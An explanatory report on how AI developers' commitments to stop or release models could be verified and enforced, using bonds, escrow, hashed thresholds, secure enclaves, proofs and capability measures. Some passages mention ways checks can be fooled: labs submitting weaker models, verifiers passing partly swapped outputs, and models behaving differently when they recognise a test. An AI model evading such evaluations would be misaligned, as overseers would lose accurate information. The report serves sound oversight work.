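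The appeal rules are stricter than the committee's own. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) bars anyone who has worked for a member firm in the three years before nomination from serving as a reviewer. Reviewers must disclose conflicts and may withdraw. If the committee can't agree unanimously on whom to appoint, it can exclude people by an 80 percent vote, and its secretary then fills the remaining places at random. The reviewers must choose between the two leading answers without altering either. They publish their votes, reasons and any dissent. If they miss the deadline, a new panel starts again.

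The External Review Panel of the ISDA Determinations Committee explained in its *Decision* (2025) why it would not separate important conditions from mere formalities. The committee didn't know which conditions were outstanding, and the lawyer for the no side had described the distinction in several ways. The panel wrote: "A test which can be expressed in six formulations is not attractive." A release condition that required safeguards to be "substantially complete" would invite the same argument.

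The appeal took about eight weeks from the first vote, including the withdrawal. Swissinfo reports that some buyers of protection closed their trades early during that time. In January 2026, after the final ruling, the investment firm Arini, which had sold protection on Ardagh, objected to including certain bonds in the auction that would set the payout. The committee rejected the challenge, according to Bloomberg's *CDS Panel Quashes Challenge From Arini Over Ardagh’s Auction* (2026).

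ISDA's reviewers counted only four such appeals in the committees' history up to 2024. They also counted 142 questions over five years, more than half of which the committees answered within 30 days. An AI appeal would probably be harder, because Lab B and its attesters would be arguing about the facts, whereas the two sides in the Ardagh case agreed on the facts and argued mostly about the meaning of a clause.

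The industry has since separated writing the rules from applying them. A governance committee created in July 2025 can change the rules but may not take part in decisions. However, eight of the eleven firms that vote on credit events also have a seat on the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026), so the separation is between committees more than between companies. In July 2026 that committee asked for new rules to let the decision-makers use confidential information, because for years they had relied on evidence they could make public. AI attesters would have to work out how to use confidential evidence from the start.

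### The committee that qualified vaccines for donors' money

In 2009 a group of donors committed $1.5 billion to help poor countries buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease. A manufacturer could get the subsidy only if an independent committee found that its vaccine met a profile set in advance, including which strains it protected against and who could receive it. This is analogous to a release condition, because the committee's approval made a manufacturer eligible for money that donors had already promised.

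Gavi's *Independent Assessment Committee Charter and Bylaws* (2011) provides for nine to eleven members, who served as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran the scheme, shared the power to appoint and remove members with the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two manufacturers' associations. Members served terms of up to six years, renewable once, and the founding members had staggered terms.

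At least seven members must attend a meeting, and a decision needs two-thirds of those present. A member with a conflict of interest can't discuss or vote on the matter but still counts towards the seven. Read literally, these rules can make a decision impossible. If seven members attend and three have conflicts, the meeting is valid, but the motion needs five votes and only four members can vote. AI attesters could avoid this by counting only the members who can vote.

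The committee could loosen the profile if no manufacturer could meet it in time, but could not tighten it, so companies could invest in factories without worrying that the requirements would become stricter. Developers would like the same protection for a release condition, but AI tests go out of date much faster than a list of bacterial strains, and a test that models have learned to pass needs replacing. A contract could let the attesters change the test questions while keeping the required level of safety fixed.

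A rejected manufacturer could apply again but had no separate panel to appeal to. The committee made four eligibility decisions, two in 2010 and one each in 2016 and 2017, and Gavi reports that all four were favourable and unanimous. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) criticised the scheme's effect on access to vaccines, but Gavi's summaries of the meetings mention no public dispute over an eligibility decision.

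That record is less impressive than it looks, because WHO had already checked each vaccine's quality. In 2017 the committee met one day after WHO approved the product, and its members only had to apply a short list of criteria. The companies also had every reason to hand over their data, whereas an attester looking for a dangerous capability might get much less help.

### The panel that was to verify artificial general intelligence

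The nearest AI precedent was a verification requirement in a commercial deal, and it lasted six months. OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft licensed only technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

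According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue until AGI. It would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and the panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration.

The companies never published the panel's membership, voting rule or conflict rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that they had given no criteria for AGI either. An earlier agreement, according to documents reported by The Information, had tied AGI to systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit. The panel could only check a declaration that OpenAI chose to make. That works when the developer wants the trigger to occur, but a developer would never make a declaration that required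 it to stop.

In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI's payments will now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, concludes that the clause is dead. This is the most natural reading, because the payments and exclusive rights no longer depend on anything the panel could verify.

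The panel is not known to have ruled on anything, and no public dispute arose over it. Microsoft and OpenAI wanted more certainty and were free to rewrite their contract. Labs A, B and C could rewrite theirs just as easily, even with five honest attesters about to sign, unless the contract required someone else's consent to changes.

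## The view that the action should be locked in before the result is known

Microsoft and OpenAI could drop their expert panel because neither company had given up control of anything. On this view, it matters little how many attesters sign if the developer can still refuse to act, so the developer should hand over something valuable before anyone knows the result. In January, Lab B may think a stop unlikely and agree to pledge a large sum as security for stopping. By late April, it may have its best model half trained and strong reasons to refuse to stop.

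A deposit also shifts the burden of going to court to the lab that breaks its commitment, because a third party already holds its money and the lab must sue to get it back. Alaga and Schuett proposed contracts with penalties, but if Lab B breaks an ordinary contract, Labs A and C must sue and wait for a judgment while Lab B keeps training.

### Two models from other industries

Other industries have used such deposits for decades, though they are only analogies for AI. With a standby letter of credit, a company's bank promises a customer a fixed sum if the customer presents a particular document, usually a signed statement that the company has failed to perform. The bank checks only whether the document matches the wording in the letter, not whether the company really failed. Under the International Standby Practices, a widely used set of rules, the bank has at most seven business days to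 refuse a document. The company can sue afterwards, but the customer will already have the money.

Courts sometimes block payment for fraud, but the exception is narrow. In *Sztejn v. Schroder*, a 1941 New York case, a buyer alleged that crates of "bristles" contained cow hair and rubbish, and the court let the buyer's suit to stop payment go ahead. After Iran's 1979 revolution, American contractors whose banks had issued standby letters of credit to Iranian state bodies asked courts to block demands they considered baseless, with mixed success. A lab should therefore care a great deal about who can sign the document.

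The wording of the attestation matters too. When the International Chamber of Commerce revised its rules for trade letters of credit in the 2000s, surveys suggested that banks were refusing about 70 percent of documents on first presentation because of discrepancies. An AI contract could avoid most such discrepancies by including the exact text that the attester would sign.

In software escrow, a company that depends on a supplier's program may ask the supplier to leave the source code with an escrow agent. If the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program, the customer sends the agent a written notice. Under common terms, the agent forwards the notice to the supplier, which has a week or two to object. The agent releases the code unless the supplier objects, in which case the dispute usually goes to arbitration and the agent keeps the code.

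Under a standby letter of credit, the bank pays before the parties settle any dispute, whereas in software escrow they usually have to settle it before the agent releases the deposit. Software deposits also go out of date, and an AI model deposited in January might be two versions old by June. Some deposits prove incomplete when the customer needs them, so escrow agents offer to test whether they can build a working program from the deposit.

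### What a developer could deposit

| Deposit | Who could hold it | Document that releases it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed undertakings to stop | A law firm | The attester's statement that the threshold has been met | A lab breaks its undertaking anyway |
| Money | A bank | An evaluator's statement that a named lab did not stop | A false statement costs an honest lab its money, or the sum is too small to matter |
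| Access keys | Several key holders, or a cloud provider | The attester's statement that safeguards are adequate | The developer has kept a copy, or the holders lose theirs |
| Model weights | A secure storage facility | The same statement, which sends the weights back to the developer | Somebody steals them, or the developer has kept a copy |

Signed undertakings deal with each lab's fear of committing first. The three labs sign identical promises and leave them with a law firm, which delivers them only when it has all three. Lawyers often handle signature pages this way before completing a takeover. The undertakings all take effect when the attester signs. The American and European governments similarly prepared their sanctions documents before inspectors reported on Iran. Preparing the undertakings in advance removes the bargaining that might follow a bad result, but the labs still rely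 on promises.

Money gives Lab B something to lose. The bank should pay only if an evaluator signs a second statement, separate from the one that triggers the stop, that Lab B was still training after 3 May. Lab B does nothing wrong by doubling its pace of research, and if it lost money as soon as the attester signed that figure, it would have a strong reason to hide its scores. If the evaluator signs the second statement on 4 May and the bank receives it the same day, the bank would have to pay or refuse by about 13 May. That is twelve days before the appeal panel rules, so whoever receives the money should hold it until then.

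Labs A and C shouldn't receive the payment, because they would profit from accusing Lab B, and the evaluator shouldn't receive it either. A charity or public fund with no power to sign would be safer. It could also stop the labs from withdrawing the bank's promise, because under the usual rules nobody can cancel or change an irrevocable letter of credit without the beneficiary's consent. The labs could still rewrite their contract with each other.

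Access keys are better suited to release conditions. Lab B could encrypt a finished model and leave the key with outsiders until the attester signed that its safeguards were adequate. This works only if Lab B never has the whole key and keeps no unencrypted copy, which is hard for outsiders to confirm. A cloud provider could also agree in advance to limit Lab B's computing power on receiving an attestation. But several large cloud companies have invested in the labs they would be restricting, and some labs run their own data centres.

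Depositing weights has the same problem with copies. It makes the most sense for a finished model that nobody currently needs, and the least for one that the lab's researchers use every day.

Standby letters of credit, software escrow and encrypted storage are ordinary commercial services, but no frontier developer appears to have used any of them to back a promise to stop after an evaluation.

### How large a bond has to be

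Suppose, with invented figures, that Lab B would gain $2 billion by training through the stop and that evaluators would catch it 80 percent of the time. Call the gain G, the chance of detection p and the bond B. If Lab B cheats, it gains G but expects to lose p × B. Cheating stops being profitable when

p × B > G, or B > G / p.

With these figures, the bond must exceed $2 billion / 0.8, or $2.5 billion. If evaluators caught Lab B only half the time, the bond would have to exceed $4 billion, and at 20 percent, $10 billion. Paying for a few more embedded evaluators would probably be cheaper than tying up the extra billions.

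An honest lab might also lose its bond by mistake. If evaluators wrongly report a breach 5 percent of the time, a lab that obeys the stop still expects to lose 5 percent of its bond. The bond deters cheating only to the extent that cheating makes losing it more likely, so it must exceed $2 billion / (0.8 − 0.05), or about $2.67 billion. Lab B would then expect to lose about $133 million per stop even if it always obeyed, and it might reasonably refuse to join on those terms. A higher quorum for findings of breach would lower that cost but would also miss more real breaches.

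Losing the whole bond at once creates another problem. Suppose Lab B would gain the $2 billion at a rate of $200 million a week for ten weeks. If the evaluators catch it in the first week and it loses the whole bond, it has no further reason to stop during the other nine. If the chance of detection is 80 percent each week, the contract could instead require Lab B to forfeit slightly more than $250 million for each week in which it is caught training. The total at stake would be about the same, but Lab B would still have something to lose until the last week.

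The gain from cheating is the hardest number to estimate. Anthropic's commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power suggest that a few months' lead could be worth far more than $2 billion to a leading developer. The gain is also likely to be largest when the trigger is reached, because AI is then speeding up the lab's research. Each lab has a reason to understate the gain when negotiating the bond, and in some countries a court may refuse to enforce a sum that it considers a penalty. A bond that is too small would still make cheating more expensive, but Lab B might treat it as a fee.

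### Fixing the threshold with a hash

If the threshold is simply "2.0", the labs can publish it. They may want to keep other parts of the test secret, such as biology questions that would be dangerous to release. A cryptographic hash lets them prove later that nobody changed the secret parts after seeing the results:

1. The attester puts the questions, the scoring method and the threshold in one file, and adds a long random number.
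2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
3. It publishes the fingerprint in a dated public log before the test begins.
4. After the test, it shows the file to the appeal panel, which runs the same function and compares the fingerprints.

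The random number prevents Lab C from guessing the threshold. If the file contained only a threshold between 1.5 and 3.0, to one decimal place, Lab C could hash all sixteen possibilities and see which one matched. The contract should also allow only one fingerprint per test. Otherwise the attester could register thresholds of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 and later reveal whichever gave the result it wanted.

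Someone still has to compare the file with the final report. *ERC-8412*, a draft technical standard for fixing the terms of a payment in advance, draws a lesson from medical research. Leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register their trials in 2005, but a check of five major journals a decade later found that researchers still often reported different outcomes from the ones they had registered.

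### Splitting a key among several holders

Secret sharing lets several people hold a key that none of them can use alone. It works because it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic uses the integers modulo 11, which means dividing every result by 11 and keeping only the remainder. The person setting up the scheme chooses a random slope, here 3, and draws the line 7 + 3x. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, and the three holders receive its values at 1, 2 and 3:

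- Holder 1 gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- Holder 2 gets 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2.
- Holder 3 gets 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5.

Holders 1 and 2 can now recover the secret. The slope is the difference between their shares, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from holder 1's share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because a share of 10 fits a secret of 0 if the slope is 10, a secret of 1 if the slope is 9, and so on for all eleven possible secrets. Real systems use numbers dozens of digits long, so nobody can try them all.

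The scheme still works if one share is lost, but any two dishonest holders can open the deposit early. One holder can also block the opening by submitting a false share. If holder 2 reports 3 instead of 2, the calculation gives 6, which doesn't work as the key. Whoever creates the key knows all of it, so Lab B shouldn't create it. Once two holders have combined their shares, anyone who sees the result can copy it. More elaborate versions let the holders create a key, or sign with it, without assembling it in one place.

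### Smart contracts and outside facts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers. It can hold money and pay it out automatically when it receives the right message, so no bank can delay or refuse the payment. But it depends on an outside report of how fast Lab B is progressing, and it can check only that the attester's key signed that report, so it will pay even if the report is false.

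Programs can, however, reject an attestation that contradicts itself. Under *ERC-8412*, written for the Ethereum blockchain, the payer registers a fingerprint of the criteria and a list of required and optional items before any evidence exists. The verifier later marks each item as met, unmet, waived or not applicable, and the program rejects a verdict of "satisfied" if any required item is unmet. An attester couldn't approve Lab B's safeguards while recording a required test as failed. If no verdict arrives by the deadline, the money stays where it is.

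The public discussion of the draft also shows how easily such rules go wrong. One reviewer noticed that a verdict and an expiry were both valid in the second of the deadline, so an approval could overwrite a final refusal. The author fixed that. Another case fell short of the criteria without any single item being unmet, so the program would accept no verdict. People running an ordinary escrow could resolve such an error by talking to each other, but a program holding $2.5 billion would follow the faulty rule.

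Appeals are also hard to accommodate, because the deadline is set before anyone knows whether there will be a dispute. According to one participant, the median dispute on Polymarket, a betting site, took 3.3 hours to settle, but 88.5 hours if a second challenge sent it to a vote. For the three labs, using an ordinary bank and exact wording would probably be safer than using a smart contract, unless they distrusted every bank available to them.

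### Running the test in secure hardware

Developers are reluctant to share their models with evaluators, who are also reluctant to share their questions. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that can run the test without either side seeing the other's material. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a report of the software it has loaded, and anyone can check that signature against the manufacturer's certificate. Engineers call this report an attestation, but it describes the software and doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

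Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test.
2. The enclave starts, and the chip signs a report of its software together with a new encryption key.
3. The developer and the auditor check the report, then use the key to send in the encrypted model and the encrypted test.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result.
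5. The chip signs a statement linking that result to fingerprints of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

A customer can later check that a reply came from the same model. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Their enclave ran on ordinary processors, and each token (a word fragment) cost 2.2 times as much as on the same kind of processor without an enclave. They reported a cost 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but that figure is for ordinary processors without the enclave. Their prices per 100,000 tokens were $5.80 with the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip, a ratio of about 48.

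They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 percent. For a stop condition, that loss could matter more than the cost, since the compressed model might stay below a danger threshold that the uncompressed one would cross.

Newer chips largely solve both problems. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that Nvidia's secure mode causes a slowdown of under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the secure mode also encrypts the links between graphics chips, so a model can run across several of them.

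The method has now worked on a company's private model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with prompts that no model had ever processed. They cite earlier work by Nvidia that put the overhead at less than 5 percent, and report that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

Their trial still required a lot of trust in Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't conspire against them, but here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that checked the chip's report. Some of Google's code also could not be inspected. AVERI, the nonprofit that scored the answers, knowingly accepted this.

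Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test separately on several manufacturers' chips, so that each party can choose which result to trust. That makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because a flaw in any one type of chip could expose the model. Whoever hosts the enclave can also switch it off, so if Lab B were the host, it could end an unwelcome test halfway through. The contract should therefore treat an interrupted test as withheld data.

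### Proving the result mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model gave a particular answer without revealing the model's weights or requiring trust in a chip maker. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to whole evaluations. Its software converts the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions that every correct calculation must satisfy. For each test question, the developer produces a proof that the model's calculation satisfied all of these conditions using weights that match a published fingerprint. The developer can then bundle the proofs or combine them into one proof of the overall score. Checking a proof takes far less computation than making one.

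Making one used to be hopelessly slow, but the cost has fallen very quickly:

| System | Size of model | Time to make a proof | Time to check it | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds for one step | 2.7 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | No |
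| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds | Yes |

South and colleagues measured ezkl. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a much faster method that checks only selected values from a computation. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Anthropic's FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

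At FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens a second, one chip would take about 2.6 hours to prove the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each. With ezkl, proving 1,000 single-token answers from a much smaller model would have taken 32 days. An attester could therefore now prove the results of simple tests in a practical amount of time.

Tests of dangerous skills are usually more complicated. FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens at a time, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), but a simulated cyberattack can run to many thousands. FlashProve also works on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token. Sable uses a whole-number version too, and on one standard text that version's first choice of next token matched the original model's only 86.3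 percent of the time. Solberg warns that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a private model's weights, and recommends Sable for models that are already public.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that such proofs concern a stand-in, not the model that customers use. Song's alternative checks random samples of the real model's calculations. Under its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Those settings may be enough to catch a company that secretly sells a cheaper model, but a lab trying to hide a dangerous skill could spoil many answers by replacing that many tokens. Stricter settings need more samples and cost more.

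For now, secure hardware is the more practical choice for attested triggers because it can run the real model on long tasks with little overhead. Both methods are still at the prototype and trial stage, and neither has triggered a developer's commitment.

### What these tools can't do

Escrow works well for releasing something a person doesn't have yet, but Lab B already has its chips, code and current model in its own buildings. A bond can make continued training expensive, and a cloud provider can refuse to rent out more computers, but a key held in escrow can't switch off a data centre that Lab B owns. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that a regulator could one day use secure chips to confirm that a training run stayed below a computing limit, though these wouldn't detect training on chips outside the system.

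Proofs and enclaves also do not show whether the test measured anything important. South and colleagues admit that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Lab B could submit a weaker version of its model, and the fingerprint would still be genuine. The evaluator could ask poor questions or fail to draw out what the model can do. Under the three labs' contract, somebody also has to judge whether AI was the main cause of the faster progress, which neither a chip nor a proof can establish.

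### Mistakes that nobody can undo

If a bank wrongly pays out Lab B's bond, Lab B can recover the money from the fund that received it, but nobody can get a dangerous model's weights back once a storage facility has wrongly given them to outsiders.

Even a small annual risk adds up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each lab's deposited weights have a 1 percent chance per year of leaking through theft, a forged attestation or an honest mistake. With three labs over five years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14 percent. If the labs made the agreement because such a model could help kill large numbers of people, that risk is far too high to accept just to make their promises more believable.

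For the same reason, labs shouldn't pledge to publish their weights if they break the agreement. They would certainly take the threat seriously, since publication could destroy most of a model's commercial value. But publishing the weights would spread the dangerous capability, and the other labs would probably want to stop it. A smart contract would publish them anyway. Automatic execution is useful for money, where the usual worry is that somebody will back out, but the parties need to be able to cancel the publication of weights.

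A sensible contract would therefore let money move quickly but tightly restrict the movement of model weights. The holders of the key to a sealed model would wait for more signatures and the end of a challenge period before returning the key, and would return it only to the lab that deposited the model. If nobody signed, the model would stay locked. A mistake could still let Lab B release an unsafe model to customers, but Lab B could withdraw it if the weights had stayed on its own servers.

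## Whether evaluation results are firm enough to trigger costly actions

A bank that holds Lab B's bond decides whether to pay based on the wording of one document, so someone must first reduce the evidence to a yes or no, which is often hard to do honestly. METR wrote that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. In the statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

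Some people think the labs should find a number that is hard to dispute and tie their commitments to it. Others expect any such number to measure the wrong thing and prefer a reasoned judgement. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly debated a version of this question in late 2026.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits based on a measure called perplexity "and other measurements". They would not cross a limit (the stop condition) until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone (the release condition). One example of such a milestone, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

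Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea (Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, each to be passed only with adequate safeguards. Pachocki had not set a first limit or a date (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*).

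Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Take N tokens of text that the model has not trained on, and call the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Researchers also call log-perplexity the loss. Suppose the text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The logarithms are −0.693, −1.386 and −0.693, so the log-perplexity is 2.772 / 3, or 0.924. The perplexity is about 2.5, which means that the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

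GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. OpenAI saw sharp improvements in cybersecurity and mathematics once loss fell below 0.8, and at about 0.76 a model began to solve long-standing open problems. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that model. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

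The measure is attractive to anyone writing a contract because it is a single number that a lab can calculate before it has finished turning a model into a product. It also captures gains in efficiency, which a limit on computing power would miss. This already matters because the draft Great American AI Act applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

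Pachocki listed four problems with perplexity, which Mint's *Explained* quotes in full. Labs use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of the text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in ability. This last problem may be the most awkward for a trigger, because a measurement error that was harmless at a score of 0.9 could hide a dangerous jump in ability at 0.7.

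Outsiders also can't check the figures, because the test text is a private snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI admits the amount of text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has wondered whether the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The lack of public access is less of an obstacle for an attester. Microsoft has already scored one of its own models on OpenAI's text, with permission, and got 0.819. An attester could run the same test if the contract gave it the right.

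Microsoft's score is comparable with OpenAI's only because both companies split text into tokens in the same way. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 225. The score is the average loss per token, so a model scores 0.9 if its lab's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and 1.0 if the software splits it into 225. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggests reporting the loss per byte instead, which would be the same for both models, though the labs would still need to use a common text.

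### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to write code, solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

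| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the most capable of the four. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's own graph, in which the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

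Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could easily game the measure. It could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. One way would be to switch to software that splits text into fewer tokens, though reporting the loss per byte would prevent this.

The third objection is more serious, because it implies that a limit could do harm. If labs are barred from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Its automated misalignment scores also fall as the pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67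 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats those scores with caution because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The scores are also weak evidence because they cover only four models from one company.

The two companies' positions are closer than some headlines suggest. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, presents Kaplan as arguing that the limit would not work at all. But Pachocki had already conceded the first objection and asked for other measurements too, and Kaplan would keep loss and add three measures: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR spent eleven weeks trying to estimate the third, so Kaplan's set of measures would still require the judgement that a single number was supposed to avoid.

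### Other ways a result can mislead

Most scores are less precise than they look. Epoch AI gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6 on its index (90 percent interval 142.6 to 147.3) and o3 a score of 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). Because the intervals overlap, nobody could be sure which model would cross a threshold first. The best score was rising by 14 points a year at the time, so Gemini's interval covers about four months of progress. Noise can also look like a new ability. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, and two models' apparent gains disappeared when checked carefully, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

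Two reasonable measures can also disagree about the same event. Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 90 percent on its own index in April 2024, but by only 40 percent on METR's time horizon, in October 2024. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. If Labs A, B and C had promised to stop when progress reached 1.5 times its old pace, they would have had to stop under the first measure but not the second. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so an attester would also have had to decide whether AI was the main cause.

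The wording of the threshold can matter even more. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A contract that said "five-hour tasks" without giving a success rate would leave the parties arguing over a tenfold difference. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, considers 50 percent a low bar because it does not show that a model is reliable. That is a fair point about replacing employees, but an attacker who can try again needs much less reliability. A model with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

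Many thresholds contain no number. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. Two attesters could agree on every test result but disagree about whether a biology graduate has a basic technical background.

A low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full capabilities. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances, and the answers made it more confident that the measured results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR's confidence therefore depended partly on OpenAI's own answers, some of which an attester with embedded evaluators could check.

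Tests also often overstate what a model can do. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks have answers a computer can score, involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds from OpenAI's records of real work that the length of task its models could reliably finish grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on such tests implied. An attester therefore can't just adjust results upward by a standard amount to correct for weak testing, because they may already be too high.

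Tests also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. A promise to stop at 95 percent would have sounded strict in 2020 but would never have been triggered.

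Finally, the labs may already have better models than the ones tested. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Under the three labs' contract, a score from the first day of a quarter can be four months old when the attester signs. If the labs' internal models improve at METR's estimated rate, the best of them could handle tasks more than twice as long by then. Testing only released models lengthens the delay.

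### A score that straddles the threshold

Suppose the three labs add a second trigger, a score of 155 on Epoch's index, and Lab B's new model gets the same result Epoch published for Gemini 3 Pro. The best estimate is then 154.0, with a 90 percent interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the errors on each side of the estimate follow a bell curve, there is about a 35 percent chance that the true score is 155 or more.

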